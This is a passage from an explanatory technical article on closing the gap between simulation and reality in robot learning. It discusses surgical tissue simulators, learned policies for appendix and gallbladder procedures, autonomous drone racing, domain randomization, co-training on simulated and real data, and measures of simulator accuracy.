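Organs aren't uniform either. The liver has a thin capsule around it and blood vessels and bile ducts running through it. Lemine, Ahmad and colleagues (2023) explain in *Mechanical properties of human hepatic tissues to develop liver-mimicking phantoms* that laboratories remove the capsule and avoid large vessels to get consistent samples. A robot, however, has to deal with the whole organ. Collagen fibres also make tissue stiffer along their length than across it.

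The liver's stiffness is well documented because doctors use it to detect fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue. They send a vibration through the organ and measure how fast it travels.

| Condition of the liver | Stiffness |
|---|---|
| No or mild fibrosis | 2.0–7.0 kPa |
| Moderate fibrosis | 7.5–10.0 kPa |
| Advanced fibrosis | 10.1–13.9 kPa |
| Cirrhosis | 14.0 kPa or more |

*Diagnostic ranges from Impact of Short-Term Liraglutide Therapy on Non-Invasive Markers of Liver Fibrosis.*

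A cirrhotic liver can be seven times as stiff as a soft healthy one. The boundaries aren't exact, and *Multiparametric Abdominal Ultrasound as a Source of Imaging Biomarkers* puts the threshold for cirrhosis at 11.9 to 13.0 kPa. Lemine and colleagues give about 2.1 kPa for healthy livers measured by magnetic resonance, but that is a shear modulus, which is about a third of Young's modulus in tissue that keeps its volume. Entering it as Young's modulus would make a simulated liver about a third as stiff as it should be.

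Stiffness changes again after death. For *Variability of tissue mechanical response in Sus Domesticus porcine models* (2023), Malik, Drahos and colleagues squeezed the livers of five pigs with a handheld grasper while the animals were alive under anaesthesia, and then at four stages up to 72 hours after death. At a force of 5 N, the livers' stiffness differed significantly from the living value soon after death, after removal from the body and after refrigeration, but not after freezing and thawing. The researchers concluded that thawed tissue can stand in for living tissue. That conclusion is uncertain, because the thawed livers were generally stiffer than the living ones and varied much more from pig to pig, so a test on only five animals could easily miss a real difference.

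### Finite elements and faster models

The most common detailed model of an organ uses the finite-element method, which divides the organ into thousands of small blocks, often tetrahedra. The program compares each block's current shape with its shape at rest, calculates the elastic energy stored in the deformation, and applies forces at the corners that would reduce this energy. Oh, Yee and colleagues (2026), in *Contact-Stable Deformable Tissue Simulation Using Implicit Integration and Live-Pose Grasp Constraints*, describe a surgical simulator that uses the formula

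$$\Psi = \mu\,\mathrm{tr}(\mathbf{E}^2) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}(\mathbf{E})^2,\qquad \mathbf{E} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mathbf{F}^{\top}\mathbf{F} - \mathbf{I}\right)$$

The matrix $\mathbf{F}$ describes how a block has stretched and rotated. The strain $\mathbf{E}$ excludes the rotation, so a block that only rotates stores no energy. The constants $\mu$ and $\lambda$ follow from Young's modulus and how much the material bulges sideways when compressed. The sum $\Psi$ is the energy per unit volume.

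This model still leaves out much of how real tissue behaves. Its stiffness is the same in every direction, each organ consists of a single material, and simple damping replaces viscosity. Oh and colleagues took the stiffness values from published measurements rather than fitting them to the animal they were simulating.

Finite element simulation is also slow. The simplest way to advance it is to extrapolate from the current forces, but this becomes unstable unless each time step is shorter than the time a pressure wave takes to cross the smallest block. For blocks about 1.6 mm wide, Oh and colleagues estimate a limit of about 10 microseconds, or about 100,000 steps per second of surgery. Implicit methods can take much longer steps, but each step requires solving thousands of coupled equations to find end positions at which inertia and elastic forces balance.

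Faster models leave out some of the physics. A mass-spring model replaces the organ with points joined by springs. It needs little computation, but the springs' stiffness doesn't correspond directly to the tissue's measured stiffness, and the simulated organ may not keep its volume. Position-based dynamics moves the points directly until they satisfy rules such as a fixed length or volume. In the basic version of this method, the tissue's apparent stiffness depends on both the material and the number of corrections the program makes at each step.

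Engineers can also save time by using fewer, larger blocks, but this makes the simulated organ too stiff. When Oh and colleagues let the physics engine PhysX set the block size, their model of a rabbit's appendix had only 154 points and could not drape over the instrument's jaws, however soft they made the material.

A policy trained in a finite-element simulator can still transfer poorly. *Adaptive Control of the Redundant Axis of a Surgical Robot* reports that Thananjeyan and colleagues trained a cutting policy in such a simulator, and that in real trials it sometimes became entangled or deformed the material in unwanted ways.

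### Grasping a simulated appendix

In September 2026, Oh and colleagues published a simulator built to screen policies for removing a rabbit's appendix. They reconstructed six organs from a depth camera's recording of a real abdomen. The camera captured only the front of each organ, so their program added a rounded back to each one. Two simulated robot arms reach the organs through ports 6 mm wide. The left arm grasps the appendix and the right arm cuts it.

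Two of the three methods tested for advancing the simulation failed in the first frame, when points in the tissue reached the simulator's speed limit of 20 m/s. Only the implicit method kept the organs still enough to work with.

When the simulated jaws gripped the appendix by friction alone, as real jaws do, it slipped in all 15 trials, rising about 5 mm while the jaws rose 15 mm. Making the tissue stiff enough for friction to hold it would have made it behave wrongly everywhere else, so the researchers attached the tissue between the jaws to the instrument. This held it in 13 of 15 trials.

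The first version of this attachment used the tissue's resting position. If the appendix had already moved when the jaws closed, the program pulled it back by that distance in a single step, a jump of up to 17.8 mm. In the PhysX version of the simulator, the reaction pushed the instrument 13 mm out of its port. A policy trained there could learn to avoid grasping tissue a second time, although a second grasp is harmless in reality. Recording the tissue's position when the jaws closed removed the jumps.

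Some simulations still broke down, more often with softer tissue. In lifts of 30 mm, all three trials failed at stiffnesses of both 3 kPa and 6 kPa. One of three failed at 12 kPa, the published value the researchers used for the appendix, and none failed at 48 kPa. The attachment also rules out slipping and tearing, and the cutter never divides the tissue.

Oh and colleagues then simulated five lifts that a surgeon had performed on the real appendix. The simulated tissue was typically 11.8 mm from the real tissue's position. Assuming that the appendix did not move gave an error of 14.2 mm, while assuming that all of it moved rigidly with the grasper gave 5.9 mm, half the simulation's error. Changing the simulated stiffness from 6 to 192 kPa barely helped, so the researchers suspect that the error came from the appendix's attachments to surrounding tissue, which were hidden from the camera.

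The simulator is also slow. When it simulates both arms and produces the camera images, one version runs at 0.007 times real speed, so a second of surgery takes more than two minutes to simulate. Oh and colleagues present it as a way to screen policies and do not claim that it reproduces living tissue. When they added 1,009 simulated demonstrations to a policy's training data, its performance on the real robot did not improve.

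### Training without simulated tissue

Engineers can avoid some of these problems by choosing a task in which the robot touches only an instrument. In open surgery, the surgeon often places a retractor, a metal hook that holds the wound open, and an assistant then takes over holding it. In *SimRetract*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm entirely in simulation to do the assistant's job. Their simulator contains a rigid retractor and a springy hand that holds it, but no deformable tissue.

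A scripted program generated 1,500 successful demonstrations. In 1,000 of them, the program disturbed the arm partway through its approach and kept only the part after the disturbance, which showed how to recover. The policy learned to imitate these movements using images from a camera on the robot's wrist, with a mask blacking out everything except the retractor.

In October 2026, the researchers reported tests of the policy on a real robot with a model abdomen. Two surgeons set up 50 retractor positions. The robot grasped the retractor in 90% of them, and in 78% the wound stayed open as the surgeon had arranged it. The researchers also tested versions of the policy that each lacked one part of the design.

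| Version | Grasped in simulation | Grasped on the robot | Wound kept open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full design | 94% | 90% | 78% |
| No blanked images in training | 96% | 88% | 68% |
| No recovery demonstrations | 80% | 78% | 34% |
| No input for the handle's orientation | 84% | 76% | 58% |
| No straight final approach | 84% | 68% | 36% |
| Half the data | 82% | 58% | 18% |
| No smoothing of movements | 86% | 54% | 42% |
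| No mask | 88% | 22% | 12% |

*Results of 50 trials per version in each setting, from Wang and colleagues. The last column is for the real robot.*

Removing the mask reduced successful grasps by three out of 50 in simulation and by 34 on the robot. The version without it ranked third of eight in simulation and last in reality. Across all eight versions, the correlation between simulated and real grasp rates, calculated from the table, is only 0.29. An engineer who relied on simulation would have concluded that the recovery demonstrations were the most important part of the design and might have dropped the mask to save effort.

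The likely reason is that the same program drew the images for training and for the simulated test. A policy without a mask could rely on details of the simulated background, which were still present in the simulated test but missing when the policy ran on the robot. More simulated trials of the same kind would only have made the misleading 88% figure more precise.

The full design grasped an unfamiliar retractor with a similar flat handle 80% of the time, but one with a cylindrical handle only 58% of the time. The model abdomen doesn't bleed or breathe, and Wang and colleagues write that tests on biological tissue should come next.

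### Learning from recorded operations

Training a robot to imitate recorded procedures on real tissue avoids the need to simulate the tissue. In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a da Vinci robot this way for part of a gallbladder removal, in which it clips the duct and artery that connect the gallbladder to the body and cuts between the clips. They worked ex vivo, on gallbladders removed from pigs.

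People operated the robot on 34 gallbladders to record the demonstrations, which the team divided into 17 steps. According to the project page, they also deliberately put the robot into bad positions, such as a missed grasp, and demonstrated how to recover. Every three seconds, one network processes recent camera images and outputs an instruction in words, either the next step or a correction such as moving the left gripper closer. A second network turns the instruction into about two seconds of movement.

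Corrections matter because errors accumulate over a long procedure. A robot that completed each of 17 steps 99% of the time and could not recover from errors would finish only 84% of operations. Kim and colleagues' robot completed all 17 steps on all eight gallbladders in the test, none of which it had seen in training. People loaded the clips and changed the tools, but did not otherwise intervene. Eight operations are still a small sample, since a robot that failed a quarter of the time would complete all eight about one time in ten.

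The robot clipped and cut tissue in the main test, but not in a separate comparison with an expert surgeon. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary by the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains that the researchers modified the instruments to make the movements without clipping or cutting, so that the surgeon and the robot could work on the same tissue. The robot moved less and more smoothly than the surgeon but took about 41% longer. The comparison therefore provides evidence about movement and speed, but not about how well the robot's or the surgeon's clips would hold.

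### Predicting surgical results with a video model

Recordings can also train a simulator. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (Zbinden, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) adapts a video model to a research version of the da Vinci robot. Given a camera image and the robot's next 12 movements, the model generates the next 12 images. The policy uses the last image to choose the next movements, and the process repeats. The model needs no measurements of stiffness because it learns from video how tissue moves.

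The researchers tested it on four tabletop tasks with a suture pad: picking up a needle, passing it between grippers, pushing it through the pad and tying a knot. They trained three policies, each once briefly and once for longer, and ran each of the six versions ten times per task on the real robot. They then started the video model from the first image of each real trial.

The simulated and real success rates had a correlation of 0.72 when people judged the generated videos and 0.76 when an automated judge did. A correlation of 0.72 means that the simulated rates account for about half of the variation in the real ones. The correlation was lowest for passing the needle, at 0.47, and highest for tying a knot, at 0.84, though each of these two figures is based on only six pairs of success rates.

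The model also overestimated success rates, by an average of 14 percentage points according to human judgement and 15 according to automated judgement. In some videos, a needle snapped into a gripper that had missed it. Training the model without recordings of failed attempts increased the overestimate to 32.5 points. Singh's learned simulators of a walking robot had the same weakness with falls.

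Zbinden and colleagues simulated a version of Kim and colleagues' policy performing three of the gallbladder steps on ex vivo pig tissue. The policy succeeded in eight of nine simulated trials and seven of nine real ones. This match is weak evidence that the simulator is accurate, because one that always predicted success would have been only two trials off. The recordings of pig tissue also contained no failed attempts, so the tabletop results give reason to expect that the simulator overestimates success here too. The test used only one policy, so it can't show whether the simulator would rank several policies correctly.

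### From removed organs to live animals

A removed gallbladder does not bleed when the robot cuts the wrong vessel or move with the animal's breathing, and there are no neighbouring organs in the way. Kim and colleagues used red dye to imitate blood, which tests whether the policy can handle the colour but not whether it can stop bleeding. Many operations use electrosurgery, which cuts tissue with electric current and produces smoke that can block the camera's view. Tests on removed tissue also can't reveal later harm, such as a clip slipping off the next day.

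Unusual anatomy is a separate problem, because a small set of organs may contain no examples of it. *SurgVIL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) included gallbladders whose duct and artery had switched places, or that still had tissue covering them. The researchers found that adding videos of real surgery to the training data helped policies otherwise trained only on a plastic model generalize better to real tissue.

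Autonomous robots had operated on living animals before these learned policies. In 2016, the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR) stitched pig intestine better than surgeons did at the same task, although people sometimes reached in to help, as Strickland describes in *Autonomous Robot Surgeon Bests Humans in World First*. By 2022 it could rejoin the intestine of a live pig by keyhole surgery and recover from disturbances, which *ArthroCut* (2026) calls a milestone. STAR relied on a specially built camera, fluorescent markers on the tissue and a hand-written sequence of steps. Its results show that a robot can suture living tissue with this preparation, but not that a general policy could do so without it.

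Policies trained in simulation have also worked in a live animal. Researchers at the Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK) trained one by reinforcement learning in their simulator SurRoL and, according to CUHK, used it on a real surgical robot without further training. Their 2025 test covered three supporting tasks: pulling tissue aside, picking up gauze and placing clips. *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* describes a system that performed another supporting task, controlling the camera, throughout complete operations in vivo.

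In an experiment published in July 2026, two humanoid robots removed gallbladders from live pigs while surgeons controlled every movement from a console (The Next Web, *Humanoid robots just removed organs from live animals for the first time*).

A learned policy cut living tissue in 2026. Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, attached sensors to a surgeon's ordinary handheld instruments and recorded appendix removals in rabbits. They began with rabbit cadavers and used Oh and colleagues' simulator to compare 31 policy designs. The best design lifted the appendix and closed the cutter on it in 81% of its simulated runs, but strained too hard against a port in the other 19%. On the real robot, it never did so in about 18 minutes of operating on a cadaver. The simulator therefore overestimated how often this design would strain against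 the port. Yee and colleagues tried only the best design on the robot, so they can't tell whether the simulator ranked the other 30 correctly.

The simulated runs revealed a problem with the usual practice of choosing a policy by comparing its predictions with recorded movements. In one series of designs, prediction error fell steadily while the share of runs with excessive strain on a port rose from 6% to 69%. A policy can imitate individual movements well and still go wrong when it has to respond to the results of its own actions.

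Yee and colleagues retrained the chosen design from scratch on 849 demonstrations from four live rabbits. Starting instead from the cadaver-trained policy clearly reduced the prediction error only when they used a quarter of the live-rabbit data. It made almost no difference when they used all of it.

On a single day, they tested the policy on four other live rabbits. The surgeon placed the instruments, handed over control and pressed a key to tell the policy when to begin each phase. In three animals, the policy grasped the appendix, lifted it and cut through it with electric current, taking between 15 and 34 seconds. In the fourth, the robot's safety system stopped an arm at the handover because of the arm's joint position, before the policy had moved it, and the surgeon finished by hand. All four rabbits survived the following week without visible complications.

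The surgeon had to choose the phases because the system could not recognize them reliably. Its phase predictor had already failed on the cadaver, typically jumping to the final phase within about 11 seconds. In the live rabbits, seen through a different endoscope, its predictions matched the surgeon's choices only 24.6% of the time.

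## Training methods that reduce the gap or tolerate it

Engineers can't wait for a perfect simulator before they train a policy. Aljalbout and colleagues divide the remedies into methods that bring the simulator closer to reality and methods that train a policy to work despite the simulator's errors. Most successful projects combine the two, correcting the errors they can measure and training the policy to tolerate the rest.

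### System identification

System identification starts from a recording of the real machine, with the commands it received and the motion that followed. A program sends the same commands to the simulator and adjusts the simulator's parameters $\theta$, such as masses, friction and delays, until the two motions match as closely as possible:

$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \sum_t \big\| s_t^{\text{sim}}(\theta) - s_t^{\text{real}} \big\|^2$$

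The output is one number for each parameter. For the sliding block described earlier, a single recording is enough. If the block leaves the gripper at 1 m/s and stops after 10.2 cm, the stopping-distance formula gives $\mu = 0.5$.

The method can't identify the correct parameters when different values explain the same recording. If nobody measured the release speed, a 17 cm slide fits $\mu = 0.3$ at 1 m/s and $\mu = 0.5$ at 1.3 m/s equally well. The method also fails when the simulator lacks a mechanism, because the fitted values then compensate for the omission in the recorded motion and give wrong predictions for other motions. If real friction rises with sliding speed, a coefficient fitted to slow pushes will be too low for fast ones.

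Sensor parameters need fitting as well. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes a racing drone whose flexibly mounted camera shifted angle after crashes and repairs. The competition banned external tracking, so the team had no true positions to compare with. After each repair, they flew the track with a cautious policy and used the estimated flight path to calculate where the square gates should appear in each image. They then searched for the camera angles that made the calculated gates best overlap the photographed ones.

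### Residual models

A residual model can make up for a missing mechanism by adding a learned correction $r$ to the simulator's prediction:

$$s_{t+1} = f_{\text{sim}}(s_t, a_t) + r(s_t, a_t)$$

Engineers record real movements and get the simulator's prediction for each recorded moment. They fit $r$ to the differences, then train the policy in the corrected simulator. A residual model keeps the existing physics and learns only the simulator's errors, unlike the actuator networks described earlier, which replace the whole motor model.

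A well-known example comes from drone racing, in which pilots steer small four-rotor aircraft through gates while watching video from an onboard camera. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues built an autonomous racer called Swift (*Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, 2023). They first trained a policy in simulation for 100 million steps, which took 50 minutes. The policy then flew the drone on the real track for about 50 seconds while a motion-capture system recorded the drone's true position.

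Kaufmann and colleagues used those 50 seconds to make two corrections to the simulator. The first adds the acceleration that the simulator misses, estimated from the errors at the five most similar moments in the recording. The second imitates errors in the drone's vision-based estimate of its own position. At high speed, motion blur makes this estimate drift, and the drift differs from flight to flight. They therefore fitted a Gaussian process, a statistical model that can generate many plausible error curves, and drew new curves from it during another 20 million steps of training.

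Swift won 15 of 25 races against three human champions and set the fastest time by half a second. It lost four races by hitting the opponent, four by hitting a gate and two by being slower.

The researchers also tested how much the corrections mattered, though only in simulation. An earlier racing policy, a version of that policy trained with domain randomization, and a conventional planner all completed the track under ideal conditions. Once the simulator included realistic aerodynamics or vision errors, none of the three finished a lap, but Swift did. Only Swift's training had used real data, so the researchers repeated part of the test with the vision-error model available to all. The others got further, but only Swift finished reliably.

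A residual model is reliable only in situations similar to those in its recorded data. Swift's corrections apply to one type of drone on one track, and its vision can fail if the lighting changes. Collecting the data also required a motion-capture system, which few places outside laboratories have.

### Racing since Swift

In April 2025, a competition in Abu Dhabi allowed neither external tracking nor precise measurement of the track, and the drones had one camera and a motion sensor. Bahnam and colleagues' drone reached 100 km/h and won both the time trial for autonomous teams and a knockout tournament against human champions. Its best time was 16.56 seconds, and the fastest human time in the tournament was 19.14. The victory was less clear-cut than those times suggest, because none of its three human opponents finished their race against it, and in the final it did not finish either.

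Swift's policy chose the total thrust and the drone's rotation speeds, as a human pilot does, and left the individual motors to a conventional controller. Kaufmann and colleagues preferred these commands partly because they transfer well from simulation to reality. Bahnam and colleagues' network commands the motors directly, 500 times a second, which exposes it to more of the simulator's errors. Its success suggests that training on varied simulators can compensate for that exposure.

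A human, Minchan Kim, won the next contest in January 2026, beating an autonomous drone from the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) in a best-of-nine series. The series went to the last race, where the drone hit a gate and could not recover (DroneLife, 2026).

Policies trained alone still handle opponents poorly. Bahnam and colleagues' drone finished only third in a race of four autonomous drones because it had no way to avoid collisions. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained drones to race each other and then flew them against a human pilot without further training on the real aircraft, though its simulator already included real flight data as well as physics equations. The drones also received their positions from 42 motion-capture cameras, an advantage that the Abu Dhabi rules would have forbidden.

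### Reconstructing a real scene

The two methods above correct how things move. Scene reconstruction uses video of a real room or table to build a simulated copy, including its shapes and appearance. *DREAM* (Sato, Matsushima and colleagues, 2026) starts with a short video from a handheld camera. Software works out where the camera was in each frame and represents the scene as a cloud of soft coloured blobs. This technique, called Gaussian splatting, can produce realistic images from new viewpoints. Another program generates a 3D model of each movable object from a few photographs.

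The blobs supply only the images. The physics engine simulates a much simpler world with the robot, the movable objects and a flat surface. A language model translates an instruction such as "put the blue block into the red bowl" into a goal, and a planner computes movements that achieve it. The system then rearranges the objects and adapts the planned movements to create more demonstrations. Only about a third of these attempts pass its checks for success and physical plausibility.

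*SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues, 2026) copies a scene and also generates variants with different objects, layouts or tasks. For example, a mug might get a different handle, or move from beside a tray to on top of it. Policies trained only on simulated data worked on real robots, and adding variants of objects, layouts and tasks improved their average success by 17%, 21% and 40% respectively. On tasks absent from training, the policies succeeded only 29% of the time.

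A video shows shape and colour much better than mass or friction. Ranawaka and colleagues use a model trained on images and text to estimate mass and friction. Such a model might recognize a wooden block on a wooden table, but it can't determine from their appearance whether the friction coefficient is 0.3 or 0.5, a difference that would change the sliding distance by 7 cm. Sato and colleagues' version also requires a static scene and rigid objects.

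### Domain randomization

Domain randomization gives up on finding the one correct simulator. Engineers choose a range for each uncertain parameter, and the program draws new values for every training episode. If $\xi$ stands for one set of values and $p(\xi)$ for the distribution they come from, the aim is

$$\pi^{*} = \arg\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p(\xi)}\big[J_\xi(\pi)\big]$$

where $J_\xi(\pi)$ is the policy's return in the simulator with parameters $\xi$. The output is a single policy with the best average return over all these simulators. Real performance should be good if the real world resembles one of them and if one behaviour works in nearly all of them.

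The second condition fails for the sliding block. To stop it at 15 cm, the robot must release it at 0.94 m/s if $\mu = 0.3$ and at 1.21 m/s if $\mu = 0.5$. A policy that can't detect the surface must use one speed for both. If the two surfaces are equally common in training and the penalty is the square of the miss, the best speed is 1.02 m/s, which misses the 15 cm target on both surfaces.

| How the release speed was chosen | Speed | Stops at (μ = 0.3) | Stops at (μ = 0.5) |
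|---|---|---|---|
| For μ = 0.3 only | 0.94 m/s | 15.0 cm | 9.0 cm |
| For μ = 0.5 only | 1.21 m/s | 25.0 cm | 15.0 cm |
| Smallest average squared miss | 1.02 m/s | 17.6 cm | 10.6 cm |
| Smallest worst-case miss | 1.05 m/s | 18.8 cm | 11.3 cm |
| Never beyond 30 cm, even at μ = 0.1 | 0.77 m/s | 10.0 cm | 6.0 cm |

*Calculated from the stopping-distance formula for a target of 15 cm.*

The last row shows why too wide a range makes policies cautious. Suppose the table ends 30 cm from the release point, losing the block is penalized far more than missing the mark, and some simulated tables are as slippery as $\mu = 0.1$. The policy learns to push gently on every table, so the block stops well short on an ordinary one, even though the real robot may never encounter a table that slippery.

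Bahnam and colleagues' racing policies may show the same trade-off. Three of them had practically no speed limit in their reward. Two of these trained with most parameters varying by about 40% and finished in roughly 17 and 18 seconds, while the third trained with 50% and took 19. The most reliable policy also trained with about 50%. It took 23 seconds and succeeded in 88.4% of 43 flights, but its reward discouraged speeds above 10 m/s, which would make any policy slower and probably safer. The rewards differed in other ways too, so the differences in speed and reliability can't all be due to randomization.

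Engineers therefore try to avoid choosing ranges by hand. Aljalbout and colleagues describe a method that starts with a narrow range and widens it as the policy succeeds, and another that estimates the range from real recordings. In adversarial training, a second policy learns to disturb the first, which shifts the emphasis from average conditions to bad ones.

No choice of range can add an effect that the simulator lacks. If the real table tilts sideways, the block curves, but a simulator with a level table moves it in a straight line at every value of $\mu$. Bahnam and colleagues had this problem with drones. All their policies succeeded in about 90% of simulated runs. The simulator predicted real completion times well but crashes less well, because it did not accurately reproduce errors in the drone's vision. Varying the drag and motor strength cannot prepare a policy for errors in the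 drone's estimate of its position. Swift's residual model covered these errors.

Random pushes during training can substitute for some forces missing from the simulator, because a policy that recovers from a push may also recover from a gust. They help less if the real disturbance lasts longer than the pushes or damages the aircraft. TII trains its racing models with disturbances, according to *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi*, the company's account of a race it lost.

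Bahnam and colleagues won with domain randomization, so it can work for racing. Kaufmann and colleagues' earlier comparison does not show otherwise, because it tested only one way of applying the method to one policy. How well the method works depends on the randomization ranges, how accurate the simulator is at the centre of those ranges, and what the policy can sense.

### Adapting during use

The block stops being a problem if the robot gets a second try. Stopping distance grows with the square of the release speed, so if a first push at speed $v_1$ sends the block a distance $s_1$, the speed for a 15 cm slide is

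$$v_2 = v_1\sqrt{\frac{15\ \text{cm}}{s_1}}$$

If the first block slides 17.0 cm after a push at 1 m/s, the robot should push the second at 0.94 m/s. If the first slides only 10.2 cm, the second push should be at 1.21 m/s. The robot doesn't need to calculate $\mu$, but it must measure the first slide accurately. On the rougher surface, reading 11.2 cm instead of 10.2 cm would leave the second block 1.3 cm short of the target.

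A neural network can learn such a rule from randomized training if it receives a history of the robot's actions and sensor readings. Rapid motor adaptation, a widely used method, has two training stages. First, the policy trains with a short numerical summary of the simulator's true parameters as an input. Then a second network learns to estimate that summary from recent sensor readings and commands, much as a student policy learns from a teacher. On the real robot, the second network keeps updating its estimate, and the policy adjusts its behaviour in response.

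*SkyDreamer* (2025) applies the idea to a drone controlled by one learned system that turns camera images into motor commands. During training, the system learns to estimate the drone's state and physical parameters from its own recent experience. It can therefore fly different drones without being retrained and without anyone calibrating the camera's angle, which Bahnam and colleagues did again after crashes. It reached 21 m/s on real drones.

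To adapt, a robot needs informative experience before it has to perform the task. A robot with only one push learns the friction too late, unless it nudges the block first. Aljalbout and colleagues describe policies that learn to make such exploratory movements. The earlier experience must also still apply when the robot acts. A worn patch halfway along the table, for example, would change the friction and spoil the second push. Because the network has practised only on simulated histories, its estimate can also be wrong when the simulator leaves out a real effect.

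### Mixed training on simulated and real data

The methods so far use real data to correct a simulator, or do without it. Mixed training, also known as co-training, feeds real and simulated demonstrations to the same policy. Maddukuri, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim-and-Real Co-Training*, minimized

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{sim}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{real}}$$

Each $\mathcal{L}$ measures how poorly the policy predicts the demonstrated actions, and $\alpha$ is the share of training examples that come from simulation. The researchers tested a robot arm with 50 real demonstrations per task and a humanoid with 20. For each task, they built a loosely matching simulation and generated between 1,000 and 10,000 demonstrations in it. They also added as many as 60,000 demonstrations from simulated tasks designed for other purposes.

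| Task | Real data only | Real and simulated data |
|---|---|---|
| Arm: counter to sink | 44% | 72% |
| Arm: counter to cabinet | 38% | 72% |
| Arm: close cabinet door | 10% | 100% |
| Humanoid: move a cup | 65% | 85% |
| Humanoid: put milk on a shelf | 50% | 80% |
| Humanoid: pour a ball into a bowl | 65% | 90% |
| Average | 45.3% | 83.2% |

*Success on the real robots, from Maddukuri and colleagues.*

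Without the cabinet door, the average gain falls from 38 points to 27, which is still large. Much of the benefit probably comes from the variety in the simulated data. When the humanoid had to move cups and other objects absent from its real demonstrations, simulated data raised success from 10% to 80%.

For the cup task, success peaked at 95% when 99% of the training examples were drawn from simulation ($\alpha = 0.99$), rather than with an equal split between real and simulated examples. It fell to as low as 60% when the researchers raised $\alpha$ slightly further. The dataset had 20 real demonstrations and 1,000 simulated ones, so an equal split would draw each real demonstration about 50 times as often as each simulated one, and the policy could end up memorizing those 20. At $\alpha = 0.99$, training draws each real demonstration about half as often as each simulated one. At 0.999,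 it draws each real one about a twentieth as often, so the real data have little influence.

The simulated camera's position also had to match the real camera's, but only roughly. Success on the cup task fell from 95% to 70% with the simulator's default view.

Maddukuri and colleagues mostly tested picking up and placing objects, and they expect difficulty with liquids and soft materials. In a study by Oh and colleagues, for example, demonstrations with a simulated appendix did not help on the real robot.

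### A gripper that gives way

A robot's body can absorb errors that remain after simulation and training. Hughes (2026), in *Sim-to-real transfer for manipulation with zero-shot embodiment augmentation via mechanical compliance*, used domain randomization to train a policy in simulation to pick up objects with a rigid gripper. The same policy then ran unchanged on a real robot with a compliant gripper, which yields when it presses on something.

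When the table was 6 mm higher than expected, the compliant gripper raised the share of trials that achieved a lift from 36.7% to 63.3%. Safety stops fell from 53.3% to 16.7% of trials. Compliance reduces the force that a position error produces. If an arm and gripper together resist with 10 N per millimetre, driving them 6 mm too far into a table produces 60 N. At 1 N per millimetre, it produces 6 N, and the robot can continue.

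Compliance works even when nobody has identified the cause of the error, and it acts faster than any policy. But more than a third of the attempts still failed, and a gripper that bends holds its position less exactly, which could matter when the robot inserts a tight peg. Moving slowly, another mechanical remedy that Aljalbout and colleagues recommend, makes delays and modelling errors less harmful, but it isn't an option for a racing drone.

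### Simulation or large-scale real data

Robotics researchers disagree about where most training data should come from. Advocates of simulation argue that real robots collect experience too slowly and can't cover enough objects, rooms and failures. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) makes the strongest version of this case, reporting that policies trained entirely in simulation transferred to several kinds of robot and ran reliably for hours. The company develops and sells systems that generate three-dimensional worlds, and it gave few details. Its simulations also start from recordings of the real robot, objects and task demonstrations, so the method still requires real-world data collection despite the phrase "zero real-world training data". Ranawaka and colleagues provide more detailed evidence for simulation, reporting near-perfect success on some real-world tasks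 after training on simulated data.

Real demonstrations are useful because they include effects that nobody has modelled. Many of today's general robot policies began with large collections of them. Even Aljalbout and colleagues, who write as specialists in simulation, consider it unclear whether simulation will remain a major tool for developing robots.

In August 2026, Sato and colleagues compared demonstrations by a human operator with generated ones. They trained two general policies, π0.5 and the smaller SmolVLA, on either 100 human demonstrations or 1,000 generated ones.

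| Policy and task | 100 human demonstrations | 1,000 generated demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5, block into bowl | 13 | 14 |
| SmolVLA, block into bowl | 11 | 12 |
| π0.5, two fruits onto plate | 12 | 13 |
| SmolVLA, two fruits onto plate | 4 | 1 |

*Successes in 15 trials on the real robot, calculated from Sato and colleagues' percentages.*

Generated data outperformed human data three times, each time by a single trial, which could easily be chance. It did worse once, by three trials. A generated demonstration was less useful than a human one, partly because it contained needless wrist rotations, but the system could make one in a few seconds after 36 minutes of preparation for the first task and 95 for the second. Including preparation, it became faster than a human operator after 73 demonstrations on the first task and 168 on the second. Nearly all of the time it needed was computer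 time, so an engineer could leave it running overnight.

Both policies had already learned from other robot data before the experiment, so this result doesn't show that simulation can replace real data on a large scale. It also doesn't show that real data are necessary, because more generated demonstrations or smoother movements might have helped the smaller policy. The strongest surgical result of 2026, Yee and colleagues' test on live rabbits, favours real data, though on a small scale, because their policy learned from a surgeon's recorded movements.

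Much of the disagreement arises because people have different tasks in mind. For rigid objects on a table, variety seems to matter more than exact physics, and simulators supply variety easily. For liquids, cloth and living tissue, accurate physics matters more, which gives real data the advantage, at least until simulators improve. Maddukuri and colleagues found that simulated data still helped when they increased the real demonstrations of a humanoid task from 40 to 400, which favours mixing the two. But advocates of real data have far larger collections in mind. A fair test would give both sides the same budget and the same untrained network, and run hundreds of real trials on tasks that neither side had chosen.

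## Measuring how well a simulator predicts real performance

Engineers use simulators both to train policies and to test them, including some policies trained only on real data. Whether a simulator is good enough for testing depends on what the engineer needs to decide. Tuning a motor model requires the simulated arm to move as the real one does. Choosing between two policies requires the simulator to rank them correctly. Deciding whether a robot can work unattended requires an accurate success rate. A simulator can meet one of these requirements and fail the others, so each has its own measure.

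### Replaying recorded commands

Replay error measures how well a simulator reproduces motion. As in system identification, an engineer sends a real robot's recorded commands to the simulated one, then compares the two positions $p$ at $T$ moments:

$$e_{\text{replay}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big\|p_t^{\text{sim}} - p_t^{\text{real}}\big\|^2}$$

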